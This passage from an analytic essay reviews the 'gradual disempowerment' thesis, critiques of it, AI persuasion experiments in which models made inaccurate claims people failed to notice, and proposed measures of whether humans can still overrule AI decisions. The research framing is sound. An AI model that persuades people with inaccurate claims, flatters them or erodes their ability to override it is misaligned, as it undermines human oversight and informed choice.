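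If the thesis is wrong, it matters less that the experiments can't test most of it. A set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, challenges it area by area:

- *Economy.* If people stop earning wages, the income from AI goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds.
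- *Culture.* AI may produce most of it, but people with money will still choose what to consume. Those whom it harms will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.
- *State.* Heads of government and of the leading AI companies are few enough to coordinate. If their AI systems are truthful, they will know in advance that they are about to lose control.

The critic thinks the most convincing versions of the thesis either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding power. The thesis could also come true if every human lost power even though the technical problem of controlling AI had been solved, but this seems to the critic about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes present this estimate as a guess after a couple of days' thought.

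According to the notes, it is also unclear whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. A person who hires a good lawyer gives up many decisions and gets more of what she wants. If AI systems served people's interests, delegating to them could give people more control over their lives.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection about capital. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The critic finds one version of the thesis more convincing than expected, in which about 20 AI companies and several rival blocs compete and most people come to prefer AI systems that play down what is happening. Persuasion and sycophancy would matter a lot in that world, so the experiments may be more relevant to it than to the original argument.

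Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, says that the aristocracy declined gradually and that hardly anyone now thinks this was bad. He asks whether a gradual and peaceful decline in human power might be good too. No experiment could answer that, because it's a question about what we should value. The comparison is also imperfect, since the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to AI.

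In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), writing as a philosopher drawing on sociology, objects that the thesis treats technology as the main force in history and leaves out the feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, which can reverse a trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

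Jedlička somewhat understates how much Kulveit and colleagues say about resistance. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people might not, and that resistance would be especially hard because the pressures on each institution spread to the others. Their disagreement with Jedlička is about whether resistance or these pressures are stronger. The experiments contain small signs of resistance in individuals, since the warmest chatbot put people off and most of the persuasive effects faded within months. But Jedlička's argument is mostly about collective action, such as joining a strike or founding a party that wants to ban chatbots, which a participant alone with a chatbot can't do.

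### Who would gain from persuasive AI

If the more likely danger is that a few people gain power at the expense of the rest, it matters who gets to use persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways it could concentrate influence. Rich organisations, such as large companies, national campaigns and governments, could deploy the best systems and outdo everyone else. Or, if both sides of a contest had equally good systems, power could pass to the companies that supply them, which can decide what their models will argue for. The paper also mentions that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and grassroots groups compete with better-funded rivals.

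The data best support the idea that organisations could replace the people they now employ to persuade by text with AI. AI did better than professional canvassers at changing opinions and raising money. It is less clear whether this would favour the rich. In the 2025 experiments, the four commercial models differed by only about 3 percentage points, and a small open model with a reward model did about as well as one of them. If everyone can get a similar model, the advantage may go to whoever can pay to reach the most people, which is largely how political advertising already works.

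The experiments indirectly support the worry about suppliers. Participants were bad at noticing inaccurate claims, and their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the truthfulness of persuasive AI will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy it. That gives suppliers power over what users believe, but the experiments don't show that any supplier has abused it. In the 2025 political experiments, models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions when researchers asked them to.

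No experiment has tested the hope that AI could help small groups compete with rich rivals by giving both the same model and seeing whether the gap between them narrowed. Results for Save the Children don't settle this, because it is one of Britain's best-known charities. Another hope is that AI persuasion will leave citizens better informed. That depends on how accurate it is compared with what people would otherwise have heard, and on whether people can absorb so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that they might be overwhelmed instead.

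Each participant in the experiments also talked with one persuader at a time, with no opposing persuader, while voters usually hear from several. Researchers could have every participant talk with two AI systems on opposite sides, and randomly give one side a better model or more time. If the better model usually won, even a small technical lead could be politically valuable, but if it rarely won, access to the best systems would be less of a concern than the paper suggests.

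Data from persuasion experiments may be a source of power. Hackenburg and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute doesn't let them share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects. AI companies hold far more conversations than the institute, but they usually haven't measured how each one changed the user's mind.

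### Measuring people's influence directly

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as people's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine their future. People can lose it through a long series of small delegations, many of them sensible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people may keep formal authority after their effective influence has gone, and that depending on AI doesn't necessarily mean being disempowered by it. For a permanent loss, people must also have no realistic way of getting their influence back. These definitions suggest what to measure:

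- *Who makes the decisions.* Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the amount of money they spend without supervision, and their role in courts and policymaking.
- *Whether people can reverse them.* If officials overrule an AI system in 1% of benefit claims, the system may be very good, or the officials may have stopped checking. An agency could find out by slipping in 100 recommendations that it knows to be wrong, counting how many the officials catch, and correcting the rest before they affect anyone.
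- *Whether people can still do without AI.* An agency could switch off its AI systems for a week in a random half of its offices and compare the backlogs and errors. It could also count how many people are still training to do the work.
- *Whether institutions still respond to people.* Researchers could estimate the ratio from the railway example for hundreds of policies and see whether it falls over the decades.

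All of these would be hard to interpret. Public opinion and policy can move together because the government has persuaded the public, rather than because the public has influenced the government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation to judge whether people can still understand the law, but tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. A fall in labour's share of GDP would fit the thesis, but the critic of the economic argument would expect the same fall and point out that people still owned the capital. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how ownership and political power were distributed among people, as well as how much AI systems held.

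Delegation also makes it hard to know what level of any of these measures is good. An airline whose pilots rarely fly by hand may be safer than one whose pilots always do, as long as they can take over when the autopilot fails. So a rising share of decisions made by AI is more worrying when people's ability to reverse those decisions, or to manage without AI, is also falling.

Persuasion experiments could contribute more to this question if they recruited people who run institutions. For example, civil servants could either talk with an AI system or read a neutral briefing, then decide how much authority to give the system over housing applications. If the conversation led them to give up the right to overrule the system, its influence on a few dozen officials would have reduced everyone else's influence over housing. A small sample would be enough to start testing this, and it wouldn't need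 to represent the British population.
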